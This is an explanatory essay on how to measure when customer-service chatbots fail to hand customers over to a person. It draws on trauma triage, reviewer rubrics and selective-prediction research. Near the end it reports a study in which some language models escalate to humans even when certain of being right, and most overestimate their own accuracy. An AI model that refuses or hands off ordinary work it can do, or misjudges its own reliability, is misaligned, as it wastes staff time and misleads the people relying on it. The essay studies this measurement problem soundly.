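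Vonage says the strategy has cut requests for an agent by up to 30%, and that fewer than 2% of callers asked for one immediately. It takes this as a sign that callers were getting some of their questions answered first. Some surely were, since a bot can give a caller a shop's address. But transfers can also fall because callers give up. If 1,000 people ask for an agent, the bot solves nobody's problem, and 15% of those still on the line hang up after each of the two nudges, about 720 will reach an employee. Transfers will have fallen by 28%, close to Vonage's best figure.

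The tutorial describes people who immediately ask for an agent as trying to "game the system". An advocate would say that the system tests the wrong thing because, as Brinsa argues, a process that rewards persistence makes access depend on how much free time a customer has. Someone disputing a refund during a lunch break may give up after one nudge, while someone with a trivial question and a free afternoon may ask three times and get through.

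### Counting requests

The simplest measure is the share of requests honoured, which is the number of conversations in which the customer asked for a person and reached one, divided by the number in which the customer asked. Suppose customers ask for a person in 1,800 of the hypothetical company's 10,000 conversations and reach one in 1,300 of those. The company has honoured 72% of requests and, on the advocates' view, missed 500 escalations. It also escalated 700 conversations that month in which the customer hadn't asked for a person.

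It is better to count conversations than individual requests. If a caller to the pizza shop asks for a person three times and gets through on the third, the bot has granted one request in three, but the only customer did reach a person. The two refusals should be counted in a measure of delay instead.

Delay can be counted in turns or minutes. It should be measured from the customer's first request until an employee first speaks or writes, since joining a queue isn't the same as reaching someone. An average of these times will understate the delay because it leaves out customers who gave up. Suppose 1,170 of the 1,300 customers who reached someone did so within 15 minutes. That is 90% of those who reached someone but only 65% of those who asked, and the 65% figure is the one to report.

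If 180 of the 500 who didn't get through went back to the bot and carried on, the other 320 left before reaching anyone, so the share abandoned after asking is 320 out of 1,800, or 18%. These 320 cases are the most worrying. Some would be recorded as successes elsewhere in the company's records, since Intercom can bill for a resolution when a customer asks for a person and then ignores a request for details.

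A company should separately count promised transfers that never happened. Suppose the bot told 1,400 of the customers who asked for a person that it was connecting them, but 100 of those customers (7%) never reached an employee. If the software logs a transfer as soon as the bot starts one, all 1,400 will appear as escalations, and the company will think it honoured 78% of requests. To find the 100 failed transfers, it has to match the bot's transcripts with the records of calls and chats that employees actually took.

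Callbacks need the same treatment. According to the summary on Brinsa's site Chatbots Behaving Badly, New York's required logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or got an alternative, but wouldn't show whether anyone returned a promised call. One commenter on Slashdot expects companies in California to schedule a call for the next day and then claim that the customer didn't pick up. A phone log of each attempt and how long it rang would settle at least some of these disputes.

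All these measures depend on recognizing when a customer has asked for a person. "Agent" is easy to recognize, but "is there anybody there?" and a string of swear words are harder, so reviewers need a written rule for them. They should work from the transcripts, because a bot that misunderstood a request probably didn't log it as one. If a company relies on the bot's own count, making the bot worse at understanding people could improve the company's figures.

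### Test calls

Regulators, journalists and researchers don't usually have a company's transcripts, but they can contact its bot themselves. In a test call, someone poses as a customer with a prepared problem, asks for a person at a set point, and records whether one arrives and how long it takes. The tester can then check whether that employee has the power to resolve the problem, for example by reversing a disputed charge.

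The test script strongly affects the result. Testers who ask the pizza shop's bot for a person once and hang up will report that it never connects anyone, while those who ask three times in a row will report that it always does, provided somebody picks up. A fair test would fix the number of requests in advance and report the result after each one. It should also vary the wording and the time of day, since a bot that transfers promptly at noon may have nobody to transfer to at midnight.

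A few dozen test calls give only a rough figure. If 40 of 50 calls reach a person, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Even if all 100 calls in a test get through, the bot could still be failing about 3% of the time. Tests of this size can catch a company with no working route to a person, but they are too imprecise to separate two companies that honour 75% and 80% of requests. Testers also have trouble with problems that require a real account, such as a disputed payment, unless they recruit customers.

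Test calls also cannot show how many customers a company fails. They estimate the chance that a request for a person succeeds, but only the company knows how many customers make that request.

### Customers who never ask and customers who ask at once

A count of refused requests will differ from a count of customers who needed a person. In the hypothetical company, 600 of the 8,000 contained customers needed one. Suppose that 240 of these had asked:

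| | Asked and didn't get through | Never asked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needed a person | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Did not need a person | 260 | 7,140 | 7,400 |
| Total | 500 | 7,500 | 8,000 |

The total of 500 is close to the true figure of 600, even though fewer than half of the people it counts needed a person and it leaves out 60% of those who did.

Customers have many reasons not to ask for a person. Some assume nobody is there, and others believe a wrong answer and see no reason to object. One New Yorker, in a comment to the city, described yelling at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message the staff needed to fill a prescription. That customer was badly served, but said they didn't want a direct line to a human and would have been content with voicemail. A reviewer looking only for refused requests would overlook the call.

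Some people ask for an employee before they have told the bot anything, even though they want something it does well. How often that happens depends on the subject. New York cited a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot got their returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but their billing disputes only 17% of the time. Bots have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are probably out of date. Still, a company with a gap like that has a much better excuse for nudging customers back to the bot for a return than for a billing dispute. It should at least report refused requests separately for each subject.

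Advocates can reasonably reply to the first problem that refused requests were never meant to be the only safeguard. New York's draft also bans loops and irrelevant answers, whether or not the customer asks for a person, and its count of returning customers would include some who never asked.

On the second point, advocates would dispute the label. The table counts 260 people who asked for a person as people who "did not need a person", but someone other than the customer made that judgment. Some people who ask at once are also probably reacting to earlier bots, since Gartner's 2026 survey found that most customers don't want to try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one.

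The burden also falls unevenly. Connecting all 260 to a person would cost the company between $1,300 and $2,600 a month at Microsoft's prices, as long as easier access didn't lead many more people to ask. That expense appears in the company's accounts. If the company turns the 240 away instead, they bear the losses in unpaid refunds, locked accounts and wasted time.

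## The view that trained reviewers should decide who needed a person

Quality-assurance teams, who read finished conversations to check a company's service, would prefer a trained reviewer, rather than the customer, to decide who needed a person. The reviewer checks a contained conversation against written criteria and decides whether the bot should have handed it over. This can identify people who needed help but never asked for a person and never came back. It can also show that no handover was needed when a customer demanded an employee for something the bot had already done well.

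Medicine has the best-developed version of this method. Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage gives a patient too low a level of care, and over-triage gives one too high a level. In customer support, a missed escalation is under-triage and a needless escalation is over-triage. Hospitals count the two errors separately because under-triage harms the patient who waits, while over-triage takes up staff whom other patients may need.

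### How trauma centres count both errors

When an ambulance is bringing in an injured patient, a trauma centre must decide whether to call out its full trauma team. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), which sets the standards for verified US trauma centres, lists eight criteria for doing so, including blood pressure below 90, a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, and the emergency physician's discretion.

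Later, when doctors know the full extent of the injuries, the hospital can calculate an Injury Severity Score. It rates the injuries in each region of the body, takes the three worst regions, squares their ratings and adds them up. Ratings of 3, 2 and 2 give 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. A score of 16 or more counts as major trauma. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, give the standard formulas:

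- Over-triage rate = patients scoring below 16 who got the full team ÷ all patients who got the full team.
- Under-triage rate = patients scoring 16 or more who did not get the full team ÷ all patients who did not get the full team.

For a support bot, this over-triage rate is the share of escalations that were unnecessary, and this under-triage rate is the false omission rate. The hypothetical company has an over-triage rate of 30% and an under-triage rate of 7.5%.

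The surgeons' 2006 guidelines accepted 25–50% over-triage to keep under-triage below 5%. The 2014 edition narrowed the over-triage range to 25–35% and kept the 5% limit on under-triage. Schellenberg explains in *Trauma Team Activation* that under-triage has the stricter limit because it is more likely to endanger a patient. By the 2014 figures, the hypothetical company's over-triage would be acceptable, but its under-triage would be too high.

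A support team shouldn't simply adopt these limits, though. Most missed escalations are much less serious than a missed haemorrhage, and Davis and colleagues found no study that validated the ranges even for trauma. Meeting a strict limit can also require much more capacity. They cite an estimate that trauma centres in Pennsylvania would need five times their capacity to reduce under-triage to 5%.

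Hospitals don't agree on the denominator for under-triage. Many researchers divide the number of under-triaged patients by the number of severely injured patients, which gives the miss rate instead of the false omission rate. In Sweden, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* reported both figures for the same 50 patients. They made up 4.8% of the patients who didn't get the full team, which is within the 5% limit, but 53.8% of the severely injured. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* collected seven studies that allowed the miss rate to be calculated. Their rates ranged from 15.3% to 84.6%, all above the limit.

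*Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, reports that critics fault the standard formula for making under-triage look too low where most injuries are minor. Most support requests are minor too, so a company that uses the formula should also report the miss rate.

### How the definition of need changes the rate

Davis and colleagues examined 7,031 patients at a trauma centre in Fresno, California. Staff had followed the written criteria for 99% of them, so under-triage was 1% by that standard. By the injury score, 1,256 patients should have had the full team but didn't. They made up 24% of the patients who didn't get the full team and 55% of the severely injured.

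Fewer than 5% of those 1,256 patients died, against 32% of the severely injured patients who did get the full team. The 1,256 also needed fewer operations. This suggests that many decisions classed as errors under the score were reasonable, though it can't prove that nobody suffered from the lower level of care, since the staff had sent the full team to the sicker patients. Schellenberg reports something similar from another hospital, where 16% of patients were under-triaged according to the score, but only 14% of that group died or needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding.

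Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating trauma triage precision*, tested the effect of the definition by applying eight definitions of major trauma to the same 1,384 Norwegian patients. When only patients who died within 30 days or had a penetrating wound to the head, neck, trunk or upper part of a limb counted as major trauma, under-triage was 12.9% and over-triage 89.4%. With a modified injury score, the same staff decisions gave an under-triage rate of 28.4% and an over-triage rate of 61.5%.

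Telephone triage is closer to customer support, because the person making the decision can't examine the caller. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 people who rang NHS 111, England's medical advice line, in 2020. The researchers checked who died or needed organ support within 30 days, and compared these outcomes with the advice each caller received. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* did the same for 12,653 emergency calls, where the decision was whether to send an ambulance.

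| | NHS 111 | Emergency calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Callers who died or needed organ support | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Share of those callers who got no urgent response (miss rate) | 25.8% | 5.0% |
| Share of callers without an urgent response who died or needed organ support (false omission rate) | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The emergency service missed a much smaller share of the serious cases, partly because it sent an ambulance to 84% of callers. Yet an emergency caller who didn't get an ambulance was almost three times as likely to do badly as a caller whom NHS 111 had judged non-urgent. Emergency callers were sicker. Two support bots could differ in the same way if one handled lost passwords and the other disputed payments. A manager who saw only one of the two rates could easily pick the wrong bot.

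Outcomes aren't a perfect guide to need either. A caller with mild symptoms may get sensible advice and deteriorate a week later. If an ambulance crew saves a caller's life and the caller never needs organ support, the call counts as over-triage. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, instead assessed 98,946 calls by whether the patient went to an emergency department or into hospital within 24 hours. That measure would include some serious cases that end well, but also people who went to hospital unnecessarily.

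### A rubric for support conversations

Support has no injury score, so a company has to write its own criteria for who needed a person. Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) gives one way to use such criteria. It calculates under-triage as the share of patients who met the hospital's written criteria but didn't get the trauma team. If 5 out of 100 didn't, under-triage is 5%.

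The hypothetical company could start with five criteria:

| Criterion | The customer needed a person if | From which turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lack of authority | The solution required a decision or action that the bot isn't allowed to take, such as a refund above its limit | When the request became clear | 2 |
| Fraud or safety risk | The customer reported a stolen account, a payment they didn't make, or a danger to anyone | The first mention | 10 |
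| Vulnerability | Illness, bereavement, debt or a similar circumstance made the usual process likely to harm the customer | The first mention | 5 |
| Repeated failure | The bot failed twice at the same task or repeated an answer that hadn't helped | The second failure | 1 |
| Distress | The customer showed panic or despair, beyond ordinary annoyance | The first clear sign | 3 |

The rubric needs separate rows for vulnerability and distress because a recently bereaved customer may write calmly, and a customer in a panic may only have forgotten a password. Reviewers should also be able to flag a conversation that fits none of the rows, as an emergency physician can call the trauma team for a patient who meets no other criterion. Reviewers should explain these flags in writing so the company can improve the rubric.

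A turn is a single message from the customer or the bot. The reviewer reads one turn at a time and marks the first turn where the customer needed a person. If a conversation has a marked turn but the bot never handed it over, the escalation was missed. If the reviewer marked turn 3, where the customer reported a stolen card, and the bot handed over in turn 11, the escalation was eight turns late, even though nothing looks wrong in the transfer log. If the bot handed over a conversation with no marked turn, the handoff was needless.

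The weights keep a large number of small failures from hiding a few serious ones. If a conversation meets several criteria, the highest weight applies. Suppose a change to the bot removes 100 misses due to repeated failure but adds 20 in which a customer had reported fraud. The number of misses falls from 600 to 520, while the weighted total rises by 100. With a fraud weight of 5 instead of 10, the total wouldn't change. Since nobody can prove that 10 is right and 5 is wrong, the company should publish the count for each criterion as well as the total.

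### When two reviewers disagree

Two reviewers should label the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they read 200 of the company's contained conversations and agree that 9 customers needed a person and 179 didn't. They disagree on the other 12, of which the first reviewer flags 7 and the second flags 5.

They agree on 94% of the conversations, which sounds excellent. But most customers plainly didn't need a person, so two people who flagged conversations at random, at the same rates as these reviewers, would agree on about 86%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

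κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.861) ÷ (1 − 0.861) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers agreed on only 9 of the 21 conversations that either flagged. The false omission rate in the sample is 4.5% if both reviewers must flag a conversation for it to count as a miss and 10.5% if one is enough, and reading more conversations wouldn't close that gap.

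Only some disagreements come from carelessness. A customer might tell a bank's bot that a hotel has charged them £180 twice. The bot explains, correctly, that one charge is a temporary hold and will disappear in three to five working days. The customer replies that their rent is due on Friday and they won't have enough. The bot apologizes, repeats the three to five days, and links to a page about help with money problems. The customer writes "ok, thanks anyway" and leaves.

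One reviewer marks the message about rent as the point when the customer needed a person, because the customer had described a hardship, the bot had repeated an answer that didn't help, and an employee might have persuaded the hotel to release the hold. The other reviewer finds no missed escalation, because the bot's answer was right, the bank can't force the hotel to release the hold, and an employee would have sent the same link.

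Both labels are reasonable, and rereading the transcript won't settle the disagreement, because it is about whether hardship alone is enough or whether an employee must also have been able to do something about it. The company can find out what its staff can do about a hold, decide which reading of the vulnerability criterion it wants, and add the case to the rubric as an example. A third reviewer can then choose the final label. The company should still keep the two original labels, because calculating kappa after reviewers have discussed their differences would make it misleadingly high.

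### Early research on predicting handoffs

Researchers have used turn-by-turn labels to train models that predict when a chatbot should hand a customer over to a person. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) released what they believed were the first public datasets for the task, containing 7,500 Chinese conversations about clothing and makeup from the shopping site Taobao. One of five experts marked every message in a conversation as "normal" or "transferable", and a second checked at least half of the conversations. A message was transferable if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself.

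Kappa was 0.92 for clothing and 0.89 for makeup, far above the 0.57 in the invented example. If the second expert could see the first one's labels, that would help explain the high agreement. The criteria were also broad. About 93% of the conversations contained at least one transferable message, so a company that used the same criteria might conclude that almost everyone needs a person. The 93% could also mean that the bots were poor or that the researchers picked difficult conversations.

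Liu and colleagues also devised a score that gives partial credit for a handoff close to the right moment. Most scores count a handoff one message early as completely wrong, even though the customer may be better off. The basic score is exp(−*d*²/(2*T*²)), where *d* is the distance in messages from the predicted handoff to the nearest transferable message and *T* is the tolerance. A prediction that is one message off gets 0.61 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.88 at a tolerance of 2.

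An early handoff takes up staff time and a late one tries the customer's patience, so the score has a setting, λ, for how much each matters. The score divides the exponent by 1 + λ for early handoffs and by 1 − λ for late ones. With λ at 0.5 and a tolerance of 1, a handoff one message early scores 0.72 and one a message late scores 0.37. A negative λ penalizes early handoffs more, to save staff time. In their main results, the researchers set λ to 0, which treats early and late handoffs alike. At any setting, a conversation scores 0 if the model misses a needed handoff or predicts one that nobody needed, so the score cannot penalize a missed escalation more than a needless one.

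A follow-up paper, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021), covered 13,540 conversations that customers had rated. Two annotators trained in linguistics added the handoff labels, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.88. Conversations whose transferable messages came late tended to get lower ratings. The annotators marked where a handoff should have happened, not where one did, so this is evidence that trouble near the end goes with a bad rating, but not that a slow handoff caused the rating.

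Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, reused all four sets of labels and trained models to avoid the labour cost of needless transfers. They measured this cost as the share of a model's errors that were needless transfers, and reported that they could reduce it while keeping the models about as accurate. Like a containment target, this measure has a serious weakness, because it can improve when more customers who needed a person don't get one. For example, if a model goes from 60 needless transfers and 40 missed ones to 40 needless and 60 missed, the share falls from 60% to 40% even though the model makes just as many errors.

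### A bank's agent for customers in distress

A more recent system serves customers whom a missed escalation could seriously harm. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they developed at the British bank NatWest for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. It asks the customer questions, identifies the type of case and routes it to the right team. A second agent looks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and can direct the customer to a specialist team's phone line. In the researchers' test, the second agent's precision and recall (the share of needed handoffs that it caught) were both above 90%.

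The paper also describes a routing test on about 3,000 synthetic customers. For each one, the researchers gave a language model the transcript of a real phone call and details of the transaction, and had it play the customer. With the best model, the agent classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. Because the cases came from real calls, this is good evidence that the agent can sort a wide range of problems. But it doesn't show how often the agent would miss a customer who needed a person, because nobody labelled which of these customers did.

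The precision and recall figures come from a set of trigger phrases. The paper doesn't give a margin of error or say how many phrases there were. Phrases are a sensible first test, since an agent that doesn't react to an explicit statement of danger isn't safe to use. But a vulnerable customer may never say anything so explicit. Someone might mention that their late husband used to do the banking, or agree to every suggestion without understanding it. A reviewer reading the whole conversation could notice these signs, which a list of phrases would probably miss.

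Precision would also change in real use. Suppose half the test phrases called for a handoff and the agent was right about 90% of each half, which gives a precision of 90%. If the same agent handled 10,000 live chats, of which 500 called for a handoff, it would catch 450 of them but also hand over 950 of the other 9,500, so its precision would be only 32%. Its recall would stay at 90% only if real customers' messages were as easy to recognize as the test phrases.

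The bank's experts also rated conversations for empathy and frustration, but a language model's ratings matched theirs only about 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that isn't much better than a coin toss, so distress may be the hardest part of the rubric to automate.

### Hindsight and missing information

A reviewer who knows how a conversation ended can find warning signs that weren't obvious earlier. The injury score is an extreme case, because nobody can calculate it before deciding whether to call the trauma team. In customer support, a reviewer who knows that a customer later lost £5,000 will probably see an "I think so" in turn 4 as a sign that the customer needed help. Hiding the later turns until the reviewer has judged the earlier ones reduces this bias.

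But a reviewer can also know too little. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls to hospital records and found that 11% of patients advised to look after themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department anyway. Many of those patients may have sounded as if they accepted the advice. Some surely didn't need the emergency department, but a reviewer who had only the call would not know there was anything to check. Similarly, a reviewer who has only a support transcript would not know that a refund the bot promised never arrived.

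The company can deal with both problems by having reviewers label each conversation twice. They first judge it turn by turn, using only the information the bot had at the time, and then judge it again after seeing the customer's later contacts and billing records. Suppose they find 12 misses in the first round and 17 in the second. The bot's escalation rules are at fault in 12 cases. The other 5 customers also needed a person, but better rules for reading the conversation wouldn't have caught them, so the company may have to fix its refund system instead.

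A harder problem is that reviewers usually work for the company whose bot they are judging, and may know that their manager has a containment target. The company also writes the rubric. If it changes "failed twice" to "failed three times", its miss rate will fall without any customer getting better service. The company should publish the rubric with the rate, and apply any new version to an old sample to see how much of an improvement comes from the wording.

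Trauma centres face a similar conflict, since their staff review their own mistakes. The American College of Surgeons requires the review programme to be independent of the hospital's general quality programme, and sends experienced outsiders to inspect the centre. A support team could copy this by having its reviewers report to someone without a containment target and by paying an outside reviewer to also label some of the conversations. The outsider should choose which ones and see them before the company's reviewers label them.

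## The view that the bot should hand over when its likely errors cost more than a person

The bot has to decide whether to hand over while the customer is still there, without knowing whether its answer is right, whereas trained reviewers judge the conversation after it has ended. On the fourth view, the bot should hand over when the cost of a wrong answer, multiplied by the chance of giving one, is higher than the cost of an employee's time. A missed escalation is a conversation that the bot should have handed over by this rule but kept. To count these, a company has to estimate how much an error costs and how likely the bot was to make one.

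### Systems that may decline to answer

Engineers have studied the choice between answering and handing over since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on character recognition. A machine that can't tell a 3 from an 8 can guess, or it can reject the character and leave it for a clerk. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) describes Chow's rule, in which the machine calculates the probability of each possible answer and rejects the case if the highest is below a threshold. The relative costs of an error and a rejection determine the threshold, and a higher threshold means more rejections and fewer errors.

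Researchers now call this selective prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system by two quantities:

- Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers.
- Selective risk is its average loss on the cases it answers. If every error counts as 1, this is the error rate.

For a support bot that hands over whatever it declines to answer, coverage is the containment rate. (The match isn't perfect, because a customer who leaves before getting an answer also counts as contained.)

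A system that answers only the cases it is most confident about has low coverage and low risk. Both usually rise as it answers harder cases, and a graph of one against the other is called a risk–coverage curve. A containment rate shows where a company is on the curve, but not the risk at that point.

Keeping errors rare can require a system to reject many inputs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user choose a risk level and had an image-recognition network reject enough pictures to meet it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the network answered just under 60% of the pictures, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from its top five guesses for at most 2% of those. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some problems, a system that must never make an error has to reject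 everything. A company that tolerates no wrong answers may therefore have to send every customer to a person.

### Deriving the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derive the threshold for an agent built on a language model. Let *p* be the probability that the bot is right, *L* the labour cost of an escalation and *E* the cost of an error. Handing over costs *L*. Keeping the conversation costs nothing if the bot is right and *E* if it is wrong, which averages (1 − *p*)*E*. The bot should escalate when *L* is less than (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently when

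*p* < 1 − *L*/*E*.

The derivation assumes that an error costs more than an employee's time, since otherwise the bot should never escalate. It also assumes that the employee will solve the problem.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. At Microsoft's estimate of $5 to $10 a call, a wrong answer would then cost $20 to $40.

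Suppose another company's bot starts 10,000 conversations of three kinds, and handing one over costs 1 unit:

| Kind | Conversations | Chance the bot is right | Average cost of keeping one if an error costs 4 | Average cost of keeping one if an error costs 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

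At a ratio of 4, only the 2,000 hard conversations cost more to keep than to hand over, so the bot should escalate those and contain the other 80%. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 0.90, so the middling conversations should go to employees too, and the best containment rate falls to 50%.

| Containment | Escalations | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost at a ratio of 4 | Total cost at a ratio of 10 |
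|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5.0% | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 850 | 10.6% | 5,400 | 10,500 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,350 | 15.0% | 6,400 | 14,500 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,850 | 18.5% | 7,400 | 18,500 |

If a manager forces containment up from 80% to 90% at a ratio of 4, the company saves 1,000 units of labour but gets 500 more errors, which cost 2,000 units. The bot is wrong in half of the 1,000 conversations it newly keeps, because it was already keeping all the ones it handled well. This is hard to see in the average error rate, which rises only from 10.6% to 15%.

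On this view, those 1,000 conversations are the missed escalations. Since 2,000 conversations needed a person, the miss rate is 50%. At a ratio of 10, with the same bot and customers, 5,000 needed a person and the bot missed 4,000, or 80%. Because the miss rate depends on the price a company puts on an error, the company has to report that price along with the rate.

An inequality in Hellman and Raviv's paper also gives a quick check on a bot's escalation rate. Every conversation below the threshold *t* has more than a 1 − *t* chance of an error, so a bot that makes few errors overall can't have many such conversations. Suppose a vendor claims that its bot would be right 98% of the time even if it never escalated. With a threshold of 0.75, at most 2% ÷ 0.25 = 8% of conversations can fall below it. If the bot hands over 20%, the claim is too generous, the bot is too cautious, or it is escalating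 for reasons other than doubt.

### Containment targets as a way of setting the threshold

A company can set the threshold for handing over without estimating what errors cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three methods. The designer can assign penalties to errors and rejections, cap the average loss on the cases the system answers (selective risk) and maximize the share it answers (coverage), or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. A containment target is a minimum coverage, so it fits the third method. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system answers when its expected loss is below a cutoff and declines when it is above.

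The system may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cutoff, as it does in the example at a target of 90%. The easy and middling conversations account for 80 of the 90 percentage points, so the bot has to keep half of the hard ones. Two customers with equally hard problems could therefore get different treatment.

An 80% target produces the same bot as a cost ratio of 4, but a fixed target doesn't adjust when customers' problems change. Suppose a faulty product turns 1,000 of next month's easy conversations into hard ones. With the ratio still at 4, the bot should hand over 3,000 conversations and contain 70%. If the target stays at 80%, the bot has to keep 1,000 hard conversations, which again saves 1,000 units in labour costs but adds 2,000 in error costs.

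Targets are attractive partly because the cost of an error is hard to estimate. Franc and colleagues note that the costs of errors and rejections can come in different units, and it is difficult to compare ten minutes of an employee's time with a customer's missed rent. But a manager who sets a target still assumes some ratio between the two costs. In the original example, 80% containment is best only if an error costs between 2 and 5 times as much as an escalation, and 50% is best only if it costs between 5 and 20 times as much. No ratio makes 90% better than both 80% and 100%, though all three cost the same at a ratio of exactly 2.

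A deflection target is also easier to apply than a cost threshold. The bot only has to rank conversations from safest to riskiest to meet the target with as few errors as possible, whereas a cost threshold requires it to estimate each conversation's chance of success accurately enough to tell 0.70 from 0.80.

### When the employee may be wrong too

Employees also make mistakes, so a bot with low confidence in its answer may still be a better choice than an employee who is even more likely to be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the system takes the human's abilities into account. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that type,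 the model should make the diagnosis despite its low confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule for cases in which only accuracy matters: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a cost of asking the expert. If the employee is right with probability *q*, handing over costs *L* + (1 − *q*)*E*, and the bot should escalate when

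*p* < *q* − *L*/*E*.

When *q* is 1, this is the same as the earlier threshold. At a cost ratio of 4, an employee who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. If employees are right only 70% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.45, and the bot should keep even the hard conversations. Handing those over would prevent one error in every five conversations, which saves 0.8 units per conversation, but the employee costs 1 unit.

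Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every input. That is unlikely in a support team, because an employee may be excellent at refunds and poor at diagnosing software faults, and can also have information that the bot lacks, for example from phoning the warehouse. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extended the method to several experts, which would let a bot choose between a billing team and a fraud team.

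This affects how a company should train its bot. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model too simple to learn two groups of cases at once, paired with an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably does badly on each. If it is trained together with its handoff rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group, and the larger one can go to the expert. Similarly, a support bot trained to handle every question may be worse than one trained for the questions it will answer itself.

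This makes measurement harder because the company needs *q* as well as *p*, and employees never handle the contained conversations. If escalated conversations are harder, employees' success on them is a poor guide to how they would do on the contained ones.

### Testing whether models know when to escalate

A threshold of 0.75 is useful only if the bot can estimate its own accuracy reasonably well and acts on that estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both in eight language models from four families. They used records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They also ran a side test on moral dilemmas about driverless cars. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

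In most runs, the prompt gave an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. To measure how cautious each model was, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different stated accuracies and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold. The last column below applies the threshold formula in reverse to show how costly an error would have to be to justify that much caution.

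| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same company, but their thresholds differ by 38 points. Replacing one with the other could sharply raise a company's containment rate for reasons that have little to do with better answers.

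The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model–condition pairs (66%). Averages can hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was too low by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and too high by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments.

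DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. In the three-group example, suppose the bot estimates its chance of success on hard conversations at 0.80 instead of 0.50. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so the bot keeps every conversation, and the total cost rises from 5,400 to 7,400. If it underestimates its chance on middling conversations at 0.70, it hands them over needlessly, and the total cost is 6,000.

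Telling the models about costs helped some of them. The researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and counted how often each model made the cheaper choice given the stated accuracy:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
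| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

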